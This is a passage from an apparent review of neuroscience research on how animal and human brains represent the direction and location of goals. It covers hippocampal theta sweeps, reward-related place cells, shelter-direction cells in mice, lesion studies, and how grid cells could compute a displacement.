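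The sinks and the sweeps also come from the same spikes of the same five rats, so their agreement about the goal doesn't independently confirm either. Tang and colleagues' study is more useful here because it used new recordings. Their rats either searched at random for water or remembered three water sources that moved between sessions. According to *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026), the sweeps alternated left and right during random search. In the memory task they still alternated, but with goal-directed sweeps interspersed. The goal-directed sweeps predicted the rats' upcoming paths to remembered goals, unlike the sweeps on the honeycomb maze, where the direct path is usually unavailable.

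### A goal, or whatever the rat is attending to?

Sweeps can also turn toward things that are not remembered goals. *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* (Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the alternating sweeps adapt to an animal's needs. The experimenters hung a piece of food from a fishing rod and moved it fast and unpredictably while a rat chased it, as described in *The Brain's Searchlight* (Norwegian SciTech News). Mesa reports that the sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food, even when the rat could not reach it. When a rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned to it before the rat did.

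Edvard Moser, who worked on the chase study, told Mesa that a sweep's target can be anything that momentarily holds the animal's attention. The honeycomb data are consistent with this. The goal platform is unmarked, so the rat can't be sweeping to something visible, but a hungry rat presumably attends to the place where it expects food. To test whether sweeps follow the goal or attention, an experiment would need a rat to attend to one place while heading for another. According to Mesa, it is also unclear whether the two kinds of sweep come from one mechanism.

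The experiments on the honeycomb maze and in the home-well arena did not interfere with the sweeps, so the link between sweeps and correct choices is a correlation. Researchers could disrupt the order of firing within theta cycles without changing the average firing rates. If rats then made worse choices, they would probably be using the sequences. If the ConSink tuning also disappeared, it would probably be a by-product of the sequences. If the tuning survived, there would be a stronger case that single cells carry the goal direction themselves.

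Even a successful experiment of this kind would not explain how the brain computes the direction to the goal. The sweeps may show how the hippocampus uses that direction, but the model's ring of direction cells receives the correct allocentric direction from the rat to the goal at every moment. Something outside the model has to calculate it by subtracting the rat's position from the remembered position of the food. Yu and colleagues suggest the retrosplenial cortex or the medial prefrontal cortex as the source, but they did not record from either.

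## What happens to the hippocampal map when the goal moves?

The model of goal-directed sweeps requires a memory of where the food is. The hippocampus is an obvious place to look for one, because its map often changes when an experimenter moves a goal. Place cells could shift their fields toward the new goal, or keep their fields but fire more or less strongly in them. Alternatively, a few cells could fire at the goal wherever it is, while the rest of the map stays the same. Any of these changes could produce extra activity near the goal, so that activity alone isn't enough to tell which one happened.

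### Do place fields gather at the goal?

Many studies have found more place fields near a reward than elsewhere, an effect called over-representation. *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations* reports that CA1 fields clustered near rewarded places, and that the clustering depended on dopamine signals from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain. The review *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* reports that fields accumulate at landmarks too. It also describes how, when the reward on a virtual track moved to a new site, some of the mice's place cells active at the old site shifted their fields to the new one, and others nearby joined them later.

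But place fields don't always gather at goals. In *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019) trained six rats in a round arena with two unmarked goal zones. When a rat waited in either zone for 2 seconds, an overhead dispenser dropped a pellet, which rolled to an unpredictable spot. Because the rat had to search for the pellet, it covered the whole floor and began its next trip from a different place each time. In some sessions, the rat got three pellets, or none, for waiting in one of the zones.

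The rats preferred the zone that gave more food, but place fields did not cluster at either zone, and the cells' firing did not depend on the amount of food. However, while a rat waited in a goal zone, cells with fields elsewhere in the arena fired more and more.

Duvelle and colleagues list several differences between tasks that might explain the mixed findings, including whether the animal keeps repeating the same path. That explanation fits the results from linear tracks, where over-representation is common, and from their own arena. It also fits the everyday memory task, in which Gobbo and colleagues found no excess of fields at the rewarded well. However, the well changed daily, so an excess had little time to develop. The arena rats also never ate at the goal, whereas on a typical track food or water arrives there. These comparisons therefore can't show that repetition explains the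 mixed findings.

Repeating a path doesn't guarantee over-representation of the goal either. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* (Grieves, Wood and Dudchenko, 2016), rats ran the same few routes repeatedly, and the number of active place cells was highest near the start and fell steadily toward the goals.

### Routes and destinations

Grieves and colleagues built a maze with one start box, three goal boxes and four routes, which overlapped at first. Food stayed in one goal box for at least 11 trials and then moved to another. In mazes like this, a place cell often fires more strongly in the start box or the shared corridor before one kind of trip than before another. If every destination has its own route, this difference can't show whether the cell signals the route or the intended destination, although some researchers had taken it as a sign of the destination.

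Two of the four routes led to the same box in the centre. A cell that signals the destination should fire similarly before both trips, while one that signals the route should fire differently. Of 377 place cells in eight rats, 48 had a firing pattern clear enough to classify. Of these, 33 fired more for one or both of the routes to the centre box, and all but two of them did so for only one route.

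The abstract's figure of 95.8% route cells (46 of 48) includes 15 cells that favoured a route to one of the outer boxes. Route and destination coincide there, so those cells can't show which of the two is coded. Excluding them leaves 31 of 33, or 94%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The rats apparently recognised the centre box as one place. Their place cells fired more similarly inside it across the two routes (a correlation of 0.5) than between any two different boxes (below 0.4). A transparent barrier closed one of the two routes to the centre box, which is a more serious concern because it may have pushed the rats into learning routes. A second group trained without the barrier, but most of those rats settled on one of the two routes.

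Gobbo and colleagues found a different result in the everyday memory task. They recorded CA1 with calcium imaging, in which a miniature microscope films neurons that glow more brightly when active. In the 10 seconds before a rat left the start box, when the rewarded well could be 1.5 m away, many of the active cells had place fields at the wells. Most of this activity corresponded to a single well in rats trained with varied starts, but it often corresponded to two or more in rats trained with a fixed start.

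Cells with fields at the rewarded well accounted for more of this activity before correct choices than before wrong ones. Some of them were active before trips to that well from several different start boxes, so they can't have been signalling one particular route. On the first trial of the day, when no rat could know which well held food, cells with fields at the well the rat was about to try first showed extra activity. This suggests the activity is related to where the rat is going, not only to where it remembers finding food. Calcium signals are too slow to show whether the cells fired in rapid sequences.

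These findings are compatible with those from the maze, partly because they concern different kinds of firing. Grieves and colleagues measured how strongly cells fired at the rat's location, while Gobbo and colleagues looked at cells whose fields were elsewhere. The rats had also learned different things, since one group ran four fixed routes and the other had to find a place from several sides. Grieves and colleagues expected that other tasks might reveal more coding of goals.

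### Cells that fire near the reward wherever it is

Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, looked for cells whose activity follows the reward. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor and received water either 366 cm or 166 cm from the start, with the location alternating between blocks of trials. The water always came from the same tube near the mouse's mouth, so nothing visible marked the reward location. The researchers imaged 19,618 neurons in six mice, in CA1 and in the subiculum, another output region of the hippocampus.

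Among the cells with a field in both conditions, many kept the same field and others changed unpredictably. But 4.2% of them, about 160 cells or 0.8% of all the neurons recorded, fired near the reward both times. They seemed to be a distinct group, because cells that fired near the first reward site usually either kept firing there or shifted their firing with the reward, with few in between. About a third of the 160 fired before both reward sites, so they weren't responding to the water itself.

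Five other mice alternated between two tracks with different walls. Most place cells changed their fields at random between the tracks, but cells that fired near the reward on one track tended to do so on the other. Both tracks also had more fields near the reward than elsewhere. Gauthier and Tank estimated that 100% of this excess came from cells that fired near the reward on both tracks, with a confidence interval of 99.6 to 100%.

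If this is right, over-representation can come from a separate group of cells on top of an evenly spread map, without any ordinary place field moving toward the goal. This might explain why Duvelle and colleagues saw no excess at their goal zones, since the food arrived somewhere else. However, the reward was near the end of both virtual tracks, so a cell that fires near the end of any track would also have looked like a reward cell. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, but it didn't test whether the cells keep their role in a new environment.

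*A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo, 2025) found that the reward also affects cells that fire far from it. Eleven mice ran along a 450 cm virtual track with a hidden reward zone, which the experimenters moved seven times over two weeks, once while also switching the mice to a new environment. In an average session, 459 of 954 imaged neurons were place cells.

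When the reward zone moved within the same environment, about 21% of place cells kept their fields in the same place on the track. Another group, called reward-relative cells, shifted their fields by roughly the distance that the reward had moved. They made up about 16% of place cells, averaged over all the moves. Such a cell might fire 1 m before the reward both before and after the move, in two different parts of the track. In 75 of 77 sessions, these cells kept their order of firing relative to the reward better than chance. A decoder that used only these cells and was trained on activity from before the move could still estimate the mouse's position relative to the reward afterward, from about 1 m before the reward zone to 1.5 m past its start.

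The share of reward-relative cells rose from 13.7% of place cells at the first move to 19.4% at the last. Some of the new ones previously had fields fixed to the track, and others had not been place cells. Sosa and colleagues therefore argue against a dedicated class of reward cells. The two studies may disagree less than their titles suggest, because Gauthier and Tank tested whether cells kept their role between two tracks within a session, while Sosa and colleagues followed cells over days of learning.

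How the map changes may also depend on the part of CA1. Jarzebowski, Hay and colleagues (2022), in *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus*, found that in dorsal CA1, different cells anticipated the reward after it moved. In intermediate CA1, which lies further along the hippocampus, the same cells anticipated the reward at several locations.

Mice slow down and lick as they approach a reward, so the activity of some reward-relative cells could reflect movement. Sosa and colleagues fitted a model that included both position and movement variables. Among the reward-relative cells that the model described well, position relative to the reward was the best predictor for 33%, running speed for 21%, and position on the track for 18%. Movement therefore probably accounts for some of the cells, but not most. Neural activity also often changed before the mice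 adjusted their licking and running to the new reward zone.

The activity of the reward-relative cells looks more like progress through a repeating task than distance to a goal. More of them fired after the start of the reward zone than before it, and the sequence continued from one reward to the next. On a one-way track, the cells that fire before the reward do resemble the goal-distance cells in bats, which mostly followed the length of the remaining path. But because the mouse always runs in the same direction, the track can't show whether the cells represent the goal's direction.

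### A stable map with changing firing rates

Cells can also carry information about a goal without moving their fields. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, recorded 1,861 CA1 neurons from nine rats on a straight 2 m track with ten identical water wells, 20 cm apart. The rats went back and forth between three goal wells, one at each end and one in the middle, and had to lick at the right well for about a second to get water.

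Each session had three blocks of trials. The middle goal was at one well in blocks 1 and 3 and at another in block 2. As in the bat experiment, returning the goal to the first well helps separate the effect of the goal from slow drift.

Most of the map stayed in place. Of the neurons with clear spatial tuning, 59% had stable fields in all three blocks, and only 9% shifted their fields when the goal changed. Another 32% were unstable even between the two blocks with the same goal. Decoders trained separately on each block estimated the rat's position with an average error of 12.7 cm. A single decoder trained on all the blocks had an average error of 12.6 cm, so estimating position didn't require information about which goal was in use.

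The strength of firing did change. About 40% of the cells with stable fields fired either more or less in block 2 than in blocks 1 and 3, an effect called rate remapping. So did 32% of neurons without clear spatial tuning. The overall firing pattern was also more similar between blocks 1 and 3 (a correlation of 0.77 for place cells) than between blocks 1 and 2 (0.61). That comparison is slightly biased, because the researchers had selected place cells for having stable fields between blocks 1 and 3. But neurons without clear spatial tuning, which were not selected this way, showed a similar difference, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.23.

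### How to separate position from goal

A decoder can ignore the goal even though many neurons respond to it, because the two kinds of information can occupy different directions in the population's activity. Suppose there are only two neurons, two places on the track and two possible goals, with these firing rates in spikes per second:

| Rat's place and current goal | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
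|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, goal A | 4 | 8 | −4 | 12 |
| East, goal A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| West, goal B | 6 | 10 | −4 | 16 |
| East, goal B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The firing rates of the two neurons each depend on both place and goal, but the difference between the rates depends only on place, and their sum depends only on the goal. If you plot one neuron's rate against the other's, the difference and the sum change along perpendicular lines. The codes for place and goal are therefore orthogonal, and a change of goal doesn't disturb the estimate of position.

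With two neurons, one can find these combinations by eye. With hundreds, researchers need a method such as demixed principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of neurons that vary the most, whatever causes the variation, so a component may mix place and goal. The demixed version uses the experimenter's labels to keep them apart:

1. Average each neuron's activity over trials for every combination of position and goal.
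2. Average over the goals, which leaves the part of the activity that depends on position. Then average over positions to get the part that depends on the goal.
3. For each part, find a small number of weighted sums of the neurons from which one can best reconstruct that part.

If X is the full table of averaged activity and X_φ is the part that depends on one variable, the method chooses the matrices D and F to minimise

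‖X_φ − F D X‖²

D holds the weights that combine the neurons into components, and F converts the components back into firing rates. In the example, each neuron's goal part is 6 with goal A and 8 with goal B, and the sum of the two neurons' firing rates is enough to reconstruct it.

Golipour and colleagues kept one component for the goal, which accounted for 4.9% of the variance in CA1 activity, and two for position, which together accounted for 40.1%. The axes were nearly perpendicular, and the researchers then adjusted them to be exactly perpendicular. Activity along the goal axis showed which goal was in use but carried little information about position, and the reverse was true for the position axes.

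Along the goal axis, blocks 1 and 2 were 3.73 units apart, and blocks 1 and 3 were 1.91 apart. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found the axis by contrasting block 2 with blocks 1 and 3 pooled together, which favors exactly this arrangement. The correlations between firing patterns are better evidence because they don't depend on choosing an axis.

### What the goal signal contains

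The signal on this axis indicates the current arrangement of goals, not where the goal is relative to the rat. If the middle goal is at the fifth well, the signal is much the same whether the rat is to the left or right of that well, and whether it is running toward or away from it. An egocentric goal vector would change in all of these cases. The brain would have to recall which well belongs to the current arrangement before it could compute a vector from this signal.

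Calling this a "goal" signal may be too specific. Moving the middle well changed the length of every journey and the destination of some, so the signal could equally represent a set of routes, like the route cells in the maze with the shared goal box. Golipour and colleagues interpret it as a label for the current situation that keeps memories of different tasks done in the same place from interfering with each other.

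The signal also persisted when the rats stopped to lick. A classifier given any 2 seconds of CA1 activity from the session identified the current arrangement with 71% accuracy. To check that it wasn't just detecting the passage of time, the researchers split single blocks into three parts and labelled the middle part as if it had a different goal. The classifier did significantly worse on these false labels. This control covers a shorter period than the real comparison, so it may underestimate the effect of slow changes.

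The CA1 sequences before departure were more specific to the goal. In the last 3 seconds at a well, they often covered the path to the upcoming middle goal but covered places beyond it less often. When the middle goal moved in block 2, more of the sequences reached its new location, and this effect reversed in block 3.

### Where the signal comes from

To look for the source, Golipour and colleagues recorded 708 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 503 in the nucleus reuniens, with three rats for each area. The nucleus reuniens is a part of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. Activity along the goal axis identified the current arrangement with 88% accuracy in the prefrontal cortex and 86% in the nucleus reuniens. Position estimates from both areas were off by around 40 cm, much worse than those from CA1. Neither area indicated which well the rat would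 visit next, even as it set off.

In four rats, the researchers then silenced neurons in the nucleus reuniens with pulses of light while recording from CA1. The share of place cells with rate remapping fell from 39% to 30%. With equal numbers of CA1 neurons, the accuracy of decoding the goal arrangement fell from 73% to 66%. The error in decoding the rat's position did not change significantly (10.9 cm without the light and 11.9 cm with it). The sequences before departure were as frequent with the light as without it, but fewer of them reached toward the middle goal.

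So the nucleus reuniens contributes to the goal signal in CA1 but is probably not its only source, unless the silencing was incomplete. The rats performed about as well as usual, choosing correctly 86.5% of the time with the light and 89.5% without it. Earlier work on the same track, with somewhat different rules, found that rats with hippocampal damage could still learn and perform the task. The task is therefore poorly suited to testing whether rats use the hippocampal signal to reach a goal.

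The everyday memory task is more suitable because one version of it depends on the hippocampus. Gobbo and colleagues used light to silence dorsal CA1 while the rat was in the start box. This made rats trained with varied starts choose the wrong well more often, but it did not affect rats trained with a fixed start. Silencing CA1 for the whole trial was not significantly worse than silencing it only in the start box, which suggests the hippocampus mattered most before the rat set off.

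This doesn't prove that the cells with fields at the rewarded well guided the choice, because the light suppressed CA1 activity generally and the rats may instead have lost track of which start box they were in. Silencing the nucleus reuniens in the varied-start version would be a more selective test. If it weakened the goal signal and left the map intact, as it did on the straight track, more wrong choices would suggest that the rats need the signal to find the well.

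## Which other brain areas code the direction of a goal, and does behaviour depend on them?

The model of goal-directed sweeps needs a goal direction from outside the hippocampus, and Yu and colleagues suggested the retrosplenial cortex as one possible source. The strongest causal evidence also comes from this area, which lies near the midline toward the back of the brain. Some people with damage there still remember familiar places but can't act on the memory. They might know where the door is but not how to get to it, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Brain circuit that converts spatial goals to escape actions discovered* (2022).

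### Escaping to a shelter

Researchers at that institute studied escape instead of the search for food. They let mice explore an arena with a shelter, then frightened them, usually with a sound, and the mice ran to the shelter. Massive Science's *Scientists discover brain cells that remember where escape routes are* reports that a mouse can remember where a shelter is after exploring it for 20 seconds.

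*Spatial-memory control of defensive actions*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis from 2020, found that threatened mice run directly to a known refuge, even if this takes them toward the threat. They turn their heads accurately toward the refuge before running, so they must already know its direction. An error in this first turn is easy to measure, and the mouse has little time to correct it.

*Navigational strategies and the role of the hippocampus in mouse escape behaviour* (Phillips, 2021) compared escapes in the light and in the dark. They were similar for the first 800 milliseconds, but after that, mice in the light took faster and more efficient paths. Phillips concluded that a mouse first turns and accelerates along a remembered vector, then uses vision to refine its path. Mice needed path integration in the dark but not in the light. If any part of the escape depends on a stored goal bearing,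 it should be the initial turn and acceleration.

### Shelter-direction cells

In *A cortico-collicular circuit for orienting to shelter during escape*, Campagner, Vale and colleagues (2022) recorded 836 units in the retrosplenial cortex and 683 in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the head toward sights and sounds. They recorded from both areas at once in four mice, using Neuropixels probes, which are thin electrodes with hundreds of recording sites.

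In both areas, they found neurons tuned to the shelter's bearing relative to the mouse's head direction. The group's preprint, *A cortico-collicular circuit for accurate orientation to shelter during escape* (Campagner, Vale and colleagues), reports that the preferred angles covered the full circle and that the firing did not depend on allocentric head direction. A conference abstract with the same title (Campagner, 2022) adds that a decoder could accurately read the shelter's bearing from the population's activity.

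The experimenters then moved the shelter. Suppose a cell fires most when the shelter is 90 degrees to the mouse's left. With the shelter at the west end of the arena, the cell fires most when the mouse faces north. If the shelter moves to the east end, the cell should fire most when the mouse faces south, while a head-direction cell that fired most for north would still do so. According to Massive Science, the tuning did follow the shelter once the mouse had explored it in its new position.

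Shelter-direction cells are closer to the simplest version of an explicit goal vector than anything in the bat hippocampus, where most goal-direction cells were tuned to one goal location and not the other. A downstream circuit can read shelter-direction cells in the same way wherever the shelter is, but it would have to read a largely different set of bat cells for each goal.

The researchers also added a second shelter that looked identical but had a closed entrance. In the retrosplenial cortex, similar numbers of neurons were tuned to the closed and open shelters, but in the superior colliculus, very few were tuned to the closed one. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the cortex may represent many possible goals, while the colliculus selects the one that currently matters. Massive Science suggests more simply that the cortical cells might track any interesting feature, so "goal"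 is a safer label for the signal in the colliculus than for the one in the cortex.

The neurons signal the direction of the shelter even while the mouse is exploring and has no reason to hide, so they can't be signalling where it is currently trying to go. They seem to keep the direction of a useful place available in case the mouse needs to go there. The same may be true of the bats' goal-direction cells.

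### Silencing the connection

*Spatial-memory control of defensive actions* first showed that mice need the superior colliculus to turn accurately toward a shelter. The researchers then traced which areas send it input, disabled the likely candidates, and found that accurate escape depended critically on the retrosplenial cortex. Further tests showed that retrosplenial neurons connect directly to neurons in the colliculus.

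To interrupt this pathway, they used chemogenetics, in which neurons carry an artificial receptor and a drug that acts on the receptor makes them less active. They applied it to the retrosplenial neurons that project to the colliculus. This had three main results:

- The tuning to the shelter's bearing broke down in the colliculus, both in single cells and in the population. The thesis reports that it was disrupted in the retrosplenial cortex as well.
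- When frightened, the mice still ran, but in the wrong direction. They often stopped too early, according to Massive Science, and the institute describes their direction as random.
- The mice could still turn toward a sound that was not threatening, and Campagner reports no impairment in a task in which they navigated to a reward.

The intervention disrupted the signal and the behaviour it would be expected to guide, but left similar behaviour intact. Mice that could no longer turn, or had become indifferent to danger, would not show this pattern. None of the bat or rat studies of goal-tuned hippocampal cells included a causal test this specific.

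The experiment does not show that shelter-direction cells in particular are necessary. The researchers selected neurons by where they send their output, not by their tuning, and those neurons presumably carry other signals too. The intact behaviours narrow down what the mice lost to something like the position of the shelter, or the ability to convert that position into a turn. Testing whether shelter-direction cells are necessary would require silencing only the neurons tuned to the shelter.

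Performance on the reward task remained intact, which also limits how far the result extends. Campagner takes this to mean that the pathway selectively conveys the position of the shelter. If so, a rat looking for food on the honeycomb maze might not need the pathway. The difference may instead be due to speed, because a mouse on its way to a reward can look around and correct its course, while a frightened mouse has to turn the right way almost at once. A reward task that allowed equally little time would help to separate these explanations. The studies also overlap heavily and all come from one research group, so they are not independent replications.

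The researchers also propose that input from the cortex excites both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the colliculus, and that the inhibitory ones suppress cells that prefer other directions. This would leave a single bump of activity representing the direction of the shelter. Simulated networks of spiking neurons, constrained by the recordings, reproduced this pattern.

### Egocentric items and future destinations

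Egocentric signals also occur in the entorhinal cortex. In *Egocentric coding of external items in the lateral entorhinal cortex*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) recorded from its lateral and medial parts in rats. Many lateral neurons were tuned to the egocentric bearing of external items, while medial neurons tended to represent allocentric bearing. However, an item is not necessarily a goal, and we can't tell from recordings alone whether a rat uses these cells to reach one.

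The orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes, has a signal more closely tied to where the animal is about to go. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, recorded from rats that ran between water wells on a straight track. Neurons there indicated the rat's next destination before it set off and throughout the journey. On error trials, the activity at the start predicted the wrong destination that the rat was heading for, so the neurons were not simply coding where the reward was.

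When the researchers briefly disrupted orbitofrontal activity at the start of a journey, the rats also made navigational errors. Like the hippocampus in the everyday memory task, the orbitofrontal cortex seems to matter when the rat sets its destination.

The orbitofrontal signal identifies a location, so the brain would have to combine it with the rat's own position and heading to work out which way to go. The shelter cells provide an angle that already takes these into account. Disrupting an area affects all the neurons there, so something other than the loss of the destination code could have caused the errors.

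### An unmarked goal that left no trace

Two studies looked carefully for goal signals in areas next to the hippocampus and found none. In the first, *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025), LaChance, Gross and colleagues trained four rats to visit an unmarked 15 cm square zone that was always in the northwest part of a 120 cm square arena. A large white card on the south wall was the only prominent landmark. When a rat entered the zone, a dispenser scattered sucrose pellets over the whole floor, and the zone could not trigger another release for 10 seconds.

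The rats knew where the zone was, as they entered it more often and spent more time in it than in the three matching zones in the other quarters of the arena. They also approached it from nearly all directions equally (mean resultant length of only 0.046), so the task is well suited to separating goal direction from habit.

The researchers recorded 415 neurons in the postrhinal cortex, which receives a lot of visual input and sends information to the entorhinal cortex. They recorded another 286 neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex or neighbouring parasubiculum of three of the rats. The table lists the main types of cell and how they responded when the researchers moved the card by 90 degrees. Some cells belong to more than one type.

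| Area | What the cells are tuned to | Cells | After the card moved by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postrhinal | Egocentric bearing of the arena's centre or walls, but not head direction | 91 | Reference points shifted slightly with the card |
| Postrhinal | That bearing and head direction together | 128 | Reference points moved by 63° to 74° on average |
| Postrhinal | Head direction | 192 | Preferred directions turned by 51° to 63° on average |
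| Entorhinal or parasubicular | Head direction | 175 | No change |
| Entorhinal or parasubicular | Place, in a grid pattern | 81 | No change |
| Entorhinal or parasubicular | Place, along a wall | 16 | No change |
| Entorhinal or parasubicular | Place, in other patterns | 99 | No change |

LaChance and colleagues looked for tuning to the goal with a search like the one for convergence sinks. For each neuron, they tried 400 points spread over the arena and kept the one to which it was most sharply tuned. For the 91 cells without head-direction tuning, these points clustered around the centre of the arena. For the 128 cells that also had head-direction tuning, the points were scattered evenly, with no more near the goal than elsewhere.

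Those 91 cells make up 22% of the postrhinal sample. If the goal had been in the middle of the arena, as it was in the main bat experiment, they could easily have been mistaken for goal-direction cells.

When the researchers resampled the data to equalize the time spent in each part of the arena, the 128 combined cells showed no difference in how sharply they were tuned to points in the goal zone and points in the matching zones. Before resampling, tuning was less sharp for points in the goal zone. In the entorhinal cortex, firing fields did not gather at the goal, firing rates were not higher there, and head-direction cells showed no preference for its general direction.

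Other studies had found that grid fields clustered near goals that moved, and that firing was stronger at a fixed goal where the animal also received its reward. In this study, the pellets landed at random across the floor, much as they did in the arena where Duvelle and colleagues found that place fields did not cluster at the goals. Both null results would be expected if some apparent goal coding is actually coding for the place where an animal eats.

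Averaging over the session could also have hidden a goal signal. Rats in this task spend much of their time collecting pellets rather than heading for the zone, so the average would dilute a signal present only on the way there. Session averages also can't show whether rapid sequences of firing point to the goal. The results are good evidence against a constant bias in single cells, but not against every kind of goal code in these areas.

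### Two maps that disagree

When the experimenters moved the card, the preferred directions of the postrhinal cells turned most of the way with it, while those of the entorhinal and parasubicular cells stayed aligned with the room. When they added an identical card on the opposite wall, many postrhinal cells became tuned to two opposite directions. The researchers had recorded the postrhinal cells first, so they checked whether the rats' growing experience could explain the difference between the areas. They found no effect of training days.

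The rats mostly kept going to the correct zone, so their behaviour agreed with the entorhinal cells. A rat that relied on the card should have gone to the northeast zone when the card was moved clockwise from the south wall to the west wall. In those sessions, the rats still entered the correct zone more often than the northeast one, but the difference in time spent in the two zones was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The card may have partly misled some rats, but it was also closer to the goal in its new position and may have got in their way.

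A rat can evidently reach a remembered place while its postrhinal cells are oriented to a misplaced landmark, so those cells probably don't direct the rat to the goal without correction from elsewhere. The entorhinal cells agree with the rat's behaviour, but this is only a correlation and doesn't show that they direct it. The experimenters also helped the rats stay oriented by always placing them at the south wall, facing north.

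### No cells for the direction of home

A rat's home cage is a familiar place of safety, so it is an obvious place to look for a lasting goal signal. Sanguinetti-Scheck and Brecht (2020), in *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion*, recorded 500 cells from the medial entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum of six rats in an arena 1 m square, first without the home cage and then with it in the centre or near the edge. The cage had two open doors in its sides.

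They tested whether cells were tuned to the cage's bearing from the rat's head, the measure used to find shelter-direction cells in mice, and found no egocentric coding of home. They also searched a grid of 289 points for the one that best described each cell's firing. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the timing of each cell's spikes 500 times and repeated the whole search after each shuffle. The convergence-sink study did not repeat its search in its time-shift test.

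Head-direction cells kept the same preferred direction with and without the home cage, and inside and outside it. Grid cells changed a little, with individual firing fields moving toward the cage. Sanguinetti-Scheck and Brecht attribute this shift to geometry, since the cage adds walls to the arena, rather than to a signal for home. They also tested control objects, including a plain box and a corridor.

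The rats may have had no reason to think about home during the comparison with the empty arena, because they were foraging for treats. In other sessions, hungry rats hoarded up to 80 food pellets in the cage in 20 minutes, so home was then a goal. The grid fields' shift toward home did not depend on this hoarding.

Lack of need is not a complete explanation, because the shelter-direction cells in mice were active during ordinary exploration. The experiments also differed in species, brain area and whether anything threatened the animal. Recording from the retrosplenial cortex of rats with a home cage, or from the entorhinal cortex of mice with a shelter, would show whether brain area explains the different results.

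### Damage to the hippocampus

The classic causal evidence about the hippocampus comes from lesions. In Wood and colleagues' honeycomb maze experiment, according to The Transmitter, all the intact rats learned to reach the goal platform by the most efficient route within 28 trials. The rats with hippocampal damage took longer to decide and chose the best route less often.

Escape also seems to depend on the hippocampus. Phillips injected a toxin into the hippocampus of mice, which disrupted their escapes to the shelter. The mice still reacted to threats and preferred the shelter, but they explored erratically. Silencing the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus, with a drug also disrupted escape. However, it made the mice more likely to freeze, and we can't tell which way a frozen mouse would have run. A third test, which used light stimulation, was inconclusive because the stimulation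 affected the mice's acceleration even without a threat.

None of these experiments shows that animals need the goal-tuned cells in particular. A lesion destroys all the neurons in the damaged area, and on the honeycomb maze about two thirds of the place cells had no convergence sink. A rat that no longer knows its own position can't work out the direction to a goal, even if it remembers the goal perfectly, so it would make the same poor choices as a rat that had lost only its goal-tuned cells. Damage could also disrupt theta sweeps, replay or the memory of which platform had food, any of which might explain the errors.

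A better test would silence only the goal-tuned cells and compare the effect with silencing an equal number of other place cells. This is hard in the hippocampus because the cells with sinks don't seem to be a fixed group. Researchers would have to identify them again for each goal and target them individually. Weakening the goal signal through its inputs, such as the nucleus reuniens, may be more practical.

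### Goal direction and distance in people

Researchers have found related signals in people, mostly with functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small volumes of brain that each contain many thousands of neurons. Howard, Javadi and colleagues (2014), in *The hippocampus and entorhinal cortex encode the path and Euclidean distances to goals during navigation*, found activity related to both the length of the remaining route and the straight-line distance to the goal. *A goal direction signal in the human entorhinal/subicular region* (Chadwick, Jolly and colleagues, 2015) reported activity related to the direction of the goal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, studied navigation in an abstract space. In their task, 33 people adjusted two features of an unfamiliar object until it matched a target,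 without knowing that each adjustment counted as a step across a two-dimensional map. Hippocampal activity rose and fell three times over the full circle of directions from the starting objects to the target. However, a signal that repeats every 120 degrees can't identify a single direction, and because people were always moving toward the target, the direction of the goal was also roughly the direction of travel. Researchers can record from single neurons only in patients who have electrodes for medical reasons, usually epilepsy. Kunz, Brandt and colleagues (2021), in *A neural code for egocentric spatial maps in the human medial temporal lobe*, found neurons in such patients that were tuned to the egocentric bearing of particular points in a virtual environment. Like the reference points in foraging mice, these points were not necessarily goals.

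## How could a brain compute the vector to a goal and steer by it?

To turn toward remembered food, a rat has to subtract its own position from the food's, and then subtract its heading from the resulting direction. Theorists have proposed several ways grid cells could do the first subtraction, but nobody has confirmed any of them. Researchers have found a circuit in the fruit fly that does the second.

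### How grid cells could encode a displacement

Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' firing patterns have the same spacing and differ only in position. Their combined activity shows where the animal is within one repeat of the pattern (the phase), but not which repeat it is in. Similarly, a clock with only a minute hand looks the same at 3:20 and 4:20.

Bush and colleagues showed how a brain could resolve this ambiguity by comparing modules with different spacings. Suppose a rat is 40 cm along a straight track and its goal is at 110 cm. Two of its modules have spacings of 50 and 30 cm. For each module, the displacement to the goal must satisfy

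displacement = spacing × (phase difference + n)

where n can be any whole number. The table gives the phases as fractions of one repeat.

| Spacing | Phase at the rat | Phase at the goal | Difference | Possible displacements (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −80, −30, 20, **70**, 120 |
| 30 cm | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −80, −50, −20, 10, 40, **70**, 100 |

Phases wrap around as angles do, so the difference of −0.60 in the 50 cm module is the same as 0.40. Both lists contain the right answer, 70 cm, which is longer than either spacing. Both also contain −80 cm, because the two patterns together repeat every 150 cm. With these modules, a rat can therefore identify displacements of up to 75 cm in either direction. A third module with a spacing of 20 cm would rule out −80 cm and double the range. Real grids have larger spacings and perhaps as many as ten modules, and theoretical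 studies suggest that their range is far greater than the distances an animal normally covers when foraging.

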